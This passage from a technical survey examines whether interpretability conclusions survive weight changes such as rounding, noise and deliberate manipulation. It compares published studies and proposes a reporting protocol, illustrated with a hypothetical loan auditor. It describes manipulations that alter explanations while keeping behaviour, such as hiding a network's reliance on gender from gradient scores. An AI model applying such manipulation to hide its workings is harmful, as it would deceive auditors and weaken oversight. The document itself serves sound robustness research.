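| 7 | 1.8% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 3.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 7.7% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 16.5% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, the model predicted text better than the original by this measure, although almost a fifth of the features had failed the test. At 6 bits, every failed feature had a correlation of at least 0.5, so a looser conclusion, such as "this feature still roughly tracks the same thing", would still have held for all of them.

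Duan also found that a feature's original activations predicted whether it would survive. In Gemma, 92% of the features in the quarter with the highest peak activations survived 6-bit rounding, compared with 5% in the lowest quarter. Pruning the smallest weights damaged largely the same features as rounding did, so some features seem to be fragile under more than one kind of weight change.

Attribution maps can also change when developers round a model's weights. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) compared Grad-CAM and LIME explanations before and after rounding on two binary classification tasks, using image or tabular data, and found that accuracy did not reliably indicate whether the explanations stayed stable.

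### Random changes of equal size

A deliberate manipulation also needs a baseline, which is a random weight change of the same size. If random changes overturn the conclusion as often as the manipulation does, the conclusion is fragile in almost every direction. If they never do, only changes in particular directions overturn it.

Kaya's experiment is a good model for such a test. Some 4-bit copies complied with harmful requests more or less often than the original models did, and Kaya wanted to know whether this came from the specific rounding errors or merely from their size. In separate tests, Kaya shuffled the errors, replaced them with random noise of the same size, and multiplied the real errors by factors from −1 to 2. The effects of the shuffled errors and the random noise averaged close to zero. Scaling the real errors changed behaviour almost in proportion, so the direction of the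 errors mattered as well as their size.

Kaya also used 8-bit copies to measure how much the results vary when nothing important has changed. These copies received a different verdict from the original on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled, so the overall rate hardly moved. Similarly, almost any weight change may alter which inputs are most important for a few applicants. A study of manipulation should report how many more explanations changed under manipulation than under a harmless alteration such as 8-bit conversion.

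However, random changes may break the model. Altaf added random noise to each weight matrix of Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of that matrix's real post-training update. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, while the real update raised it to 64.5%. Comparing a successful manipulation with this kind of noise would mean comparing a working model with a broken one.

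A fairer baseline would use the projection P from the first-order formula to remove the parts of the noise that affect the outputs, then scale what remains back to the original length. The projection works only to first order, so the researchers would still have to check that the result stays within the behaviour budget. They could also report ordinary noise to show how unusual it is for a change of that size to leave behaviour intact.

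### A comparison of eight kinds of model change

Researchers studying counterfactual explanations have already tried to put different methods on one scale. For example, a rejected loan applicant might be told that a higher income would have led to approval. That explanation is robust if the applicant would still get the loan at that income after the lender updates its model.

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, noticed that researchers had tested each method against changed models they chose themselves. Kostrzewa and Zięba compared six robust methods and two standard ones on four tabular datasets, with five networks per dataset. They made 25 altered versions of each network for each of eight kinds of change, and tested the same explanations against all of them. The table shows how many predictions each kind of change altered on average.

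| Kind of change | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Retraining on randomly resampled data | 4.92% |
| Different network design | 4.69% |
| New random starting weights | 4.57% |
| Some training labels flipped | 3.69% |
| Different training settings | 3.10% |
| Training data added | 2.18% |
| Training data removed | 1.87% |
| Small random weight changes | 0.95% |

The ranking of the methods depended on the kind of change. On the breast cancer data, 94% of the explanations from APΔS, a method designed to withstand small weight changes, remained valid after such changes, but only 11% did after retraining from new starting weights. For RNCE, the method from *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, at least 95% of explanations remained valid on every dataset and under every kind of change, although its certificate covers only small weight changes. Kostrzewa and Zięba caution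 that this success reflects how they retrained the networks, and that other ways of retraining could invalidate many of the same explanations.

The size of a weight change was also hard to interpret on its own. On the breast cancer and diabetes data, a small update changed no weight by more than 0.01. The largest weight difference between networks trained from different starting weights was 0.62 to 0.96, roughly 80 to 100 times as much. Yet such networks disagreed on fewer than 5% of predictions across the four datasets. Much of the weight difference may come from arbitrary factors such as the order of the units.

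The figure of 0.95% also understates what a small weight change can do, because Kostrzewa and Zięba chose the directions at random and so tested typical changes rather than the most damaging ones. The table therefore doesn't show that weight changes are a milder threat than retraining.

They also found that a robustness score can mislead if it leaves out explanations that were already invalid for the original network. On the wine data, only 72.8% of the explanations from a method called ROAR-LIME were valid for the original network. Of those, 93.1% survived, so just 67.8% of requests led to a lasting explanation. Studies of other interpretability methods also need to check for initial failures. Grad-CAM, for example, failed on the original chest X-ray classifier of Bhalla and colleagues.

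### Scores that already exist

The VXAI project's online catalogue, hosted by the German AI research centre DFKI, has an entry for resistance to adversarial changes of the model. It distinguishes targeted manipulations, which succeed when the new explanation is similar to a chosen target, from untargeted ones, which succeed when it is dissimilar from the original. The entry mentions a limit on the norm of the weight difference as a possible constraint, but the studies it lists limited other things or relied on the training objective to preserve accuracy.

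*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) compares explanations from two versions of a model whose weights are within a stated distance of each other. Its score is 1 ÷ (1 + d), where d is the distance between the explanations. The versions are successive training checkpoints or retrained models, so the score measures ordinary drift rather than the worst case.

Both approaches measure how far the explanation moved, not whether the conclusion flipped. In the loan example at the beginning, if d is the total shift in scores, change A would have a reliability of 0.98 even though it overturned the conclusion, while change B would have only 0.56 even though it didn't. The formula would work better if d were the loss of margin.

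### The published studies side by side

The table collects the main results from earlier sections, with accuracy losses in percentage points. The last three rows describe routine changes, which were not designed to preserve behaviour while altering the explanation.

| Study | Conclusion tested | Held fixed | Change in explanation | Accuracy lost | Weight distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heo and colleagues, VGG19 | Grad-CAM highlights the object | Accuracy | 89.2% of maps moved to the border | 0.9 | not given |
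| Anders and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | The gradient map reflects the photograph | Outputs | Maps resembled a "42" | 0.4 to 0.9 | not given |
| Dimanov and colleagues | Gender is among the top five inputs | Prediction scores, loosely | From thousands of people to under 30 | 2.2 to 5.8 | not given |
| Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, sentiment | The first word rarely ranks first | Outputs | From 8.3% to 99.5% of texts | none | network enlarged |
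| Pruthi and colleagues | The model attends to gendered words | Accuracy | From 50.3% of attention to under 0.01% | none | no original network |
| Geirhos and colleagues, Inception-V1 | The picture shows the unit's own class | Responses to photographs | All pictures in the last layer rearranged | 0.4 | network enlarged |
| Bareeva and colleagues, ResNet-50 | The picture shows a wolf spider | Responses to photographs | Similarity to a Dalmatian rose from 0.53 to 0.69 | 1.0 | not given |
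| Nanfack and colleagues, ProxPulse | Pictures show what the channel detects | Outputs | Both kinds of picture changed | 0.5 | not given |
| Nanfack and colleagues, CircuitBreaker | These kernels form the circuit | Outputs and the channel's picture | Rank correlation fell to about 0.6 | 0.7 | not given |
| Tsatsos, Llama-3.1-8B | This probe detects harmful requests | Nothing | AUC went from 0.908 to 0.925 | – | about 4.5% |
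| *Localizing Anchoring Pathways*, Qwen2.5-7B | One circuit handles low anchors in both versions | Nothing | Faithfulness fell from 0.917 to 0.291 | – | about 1.5% |
| Duan, Gemma-2-2B at 6 bits | A feature responds as before | Nothing | 51.3% of features survived | – | about 3.7% |

The distances in the last three rows are new estimates. The first two of these combine each study's result with Wang's measurement for the same pair of base and instruction-tuned models, assuming that both used the developers' standard releases. They are approximate because they are averages over the weight matrices in the models' blocks.

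These rough figures allow a comparison that wasn't possible from the original studies alone. A probe for harmful requests still worked after a 4.5% change in Llama's weights, while two versions of Qwen had different circuits for low anchors even though their weights differed by only 1.5%. This doesn't prove that circuits are more fragile than probes, because the models and tasks differ. Instruction tuning may also have changed how Qwen handles anchors, in which case its circuit should have changed too. The probe's success also doesn't give a lower bound on its radius, as the earlier calculation for rotated activations showed.

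In the table, manipulating Grad-CAM maps lowered accuracy by 0.9 points and manipulating synthetic pictures lowered it by 1.0, but this difference doesn't show that the maps are easier to manipulate. The two experiments used different networks, defined success differently and preserved different things, and a slightly better search could reverse the order.

The two studies that found no loss of accuracy don't necessarily describe the weakest methods either, because neither shows how far an existing network's weights would have to move.

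Reporting the missing distances would help, but it wouldn't be enough to rank conclusions by robustness, because attacks give only an upper bound on the smallest weight change that overturns a conclusion. If attacks overturn one conclusion with a 1% weight change and another with a 5% change, showing that the second is more robust requires a proof that no change of 1% or less can overturn it.

Comparisons within a single experiment are safer. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues tested SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on the same altered network. Integrated gradients clearly withstood that change better, but it did much worse once they adjusted the manipulation. To compare worst cases fairly, researchers need to search for the most damaging weight change against each method separately, with the same network, budget and computing time.

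### A proposed reporting protocol

The protocol proposed below combines the earlier definitions with practices from Kaya and from Kostrzewa and Zięba. Nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

Researchers should write down the conclusion, its margin and the inputs it covers before they search for a manipulation. Otherwise, they could choose whichever threshold makes the result look most dramatic. They should also report the margin's standard error.

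The behaviour budget should limit both the share of predictions that change and the average change in the predicted probabilities. Kostrzewa and Zięba recommend reporting both, because probabilities can shift a good deal without crossing the decision threshold. Researchers should check the budget on data that the search did not use.

To measure weight distance, researchers should fix the scale of the units, divide each layer's change by the length of its weights, and take the root mean square over the layers. If every layer moves by 2%, the result is 2%. The first-order formula still works if each layer's weights are divided by their length before the gradients are calculated. Researchers should also report the largest change in any one layer, in case the manipulation is concentrated there.

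The radius needs an upper bound from the best attack and a lower bound from a certificate, both in the same units. This rules out certificates like the one from Wicker and colleagues, which limits each weight's change to a percentage of its own value. If no suitable certificate exists, the report should give the lower bound as zero.

Interpreting the result requires two controls. The first uses random weight changes of the same length as the adversarial change, to test whether size alone is enough to overturn the conclusion. The second uses a network whose mechanism really has changed, to test whether the explanation changes when it should. Without the second control, a method that always gives the same answer would score well.

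Finally, researchers should vary both the distance and the behaviour budget and report the full curves. Where possible, they should repeat the whole procedure on several independently trained networks, because testing thousands of inputs on one network provides evidence about only that network.

### The protocol applied to a hypothetical lender

Suppose a lender has a small network that approves or rejects loans, and an auditor finds that gender is its most important input. The lender plans to round the network to 8 bits and update it every three months. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the rounding distance, which is the estimate given earlier.

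| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Gender has the highest average gradient score over 2,000 applicants |
| Margin | 0.08 (0.34 for gender, 0.26 for income), standard error 0.01 |
| Behaviour budget | At most 1% of decisions change, and the average probability changes by at most 0.01 |
| Upper bound on the radius | 1.8%, the best of 50 searches |
| Lower bound on the radius | 0.05%, from a certificate |
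| Random changes of 1.8% within the budget | 0 of 1,000 overturned the conclusion |
| Decisions that change when the auditor switches the applicant's gender | 14% in the original network, 13% in the manipulated one |
| Network retrained with gender shuffled in the data | Gender score of 0.04, and 1% of decisions change with gender |
| Largest fall in margin found at 0.5%, 1%, 1.8% and 3% | 0.01, 0.03, 0.08 and 0.15 |
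| Upper bound if 0.1%, 1% or 5% of decisions may change | 2.6%, 1.8% and 0.9% |
| Upper bounds for five separately trained networks | 1.4% to 2.3% |
| Routine changes | 0.9% for rounding, 3.0% for a quarterly update |

The manipulated network still depends on gender about as much as the original, so its new explanation is false. The gradient score has some use, since it fell to 0.04 when the network stopped using gender. But someone with access to the weights could lower the score without removing the discrimination, and an auditor who suspects this should test the network by switching applicants' genders instead of relying on the scores.

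Rounding changes the weights by 0.9%, which lies between the two bounds, so the protocol provides no guarantee about the rounded network. The results for random changes suggest that rounding is unlikely to overturn the conclusion, and the auditor can check this by recalculating the scores once. The quarterly update changes the weights more than the smallest successful manipulation does and may also exceed the behaviour budget, so the auditor should repeat the analysis after each update.

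The gap between 0.05% and 1.8% is the weakest part of this result. A better attack could lower the upper bound and a tighter certificate could raise the lower one, so the auditor should publish the search settings and computing time along with both numbers. Another team could then tell whether it had found a more fragile network or had searched harder.
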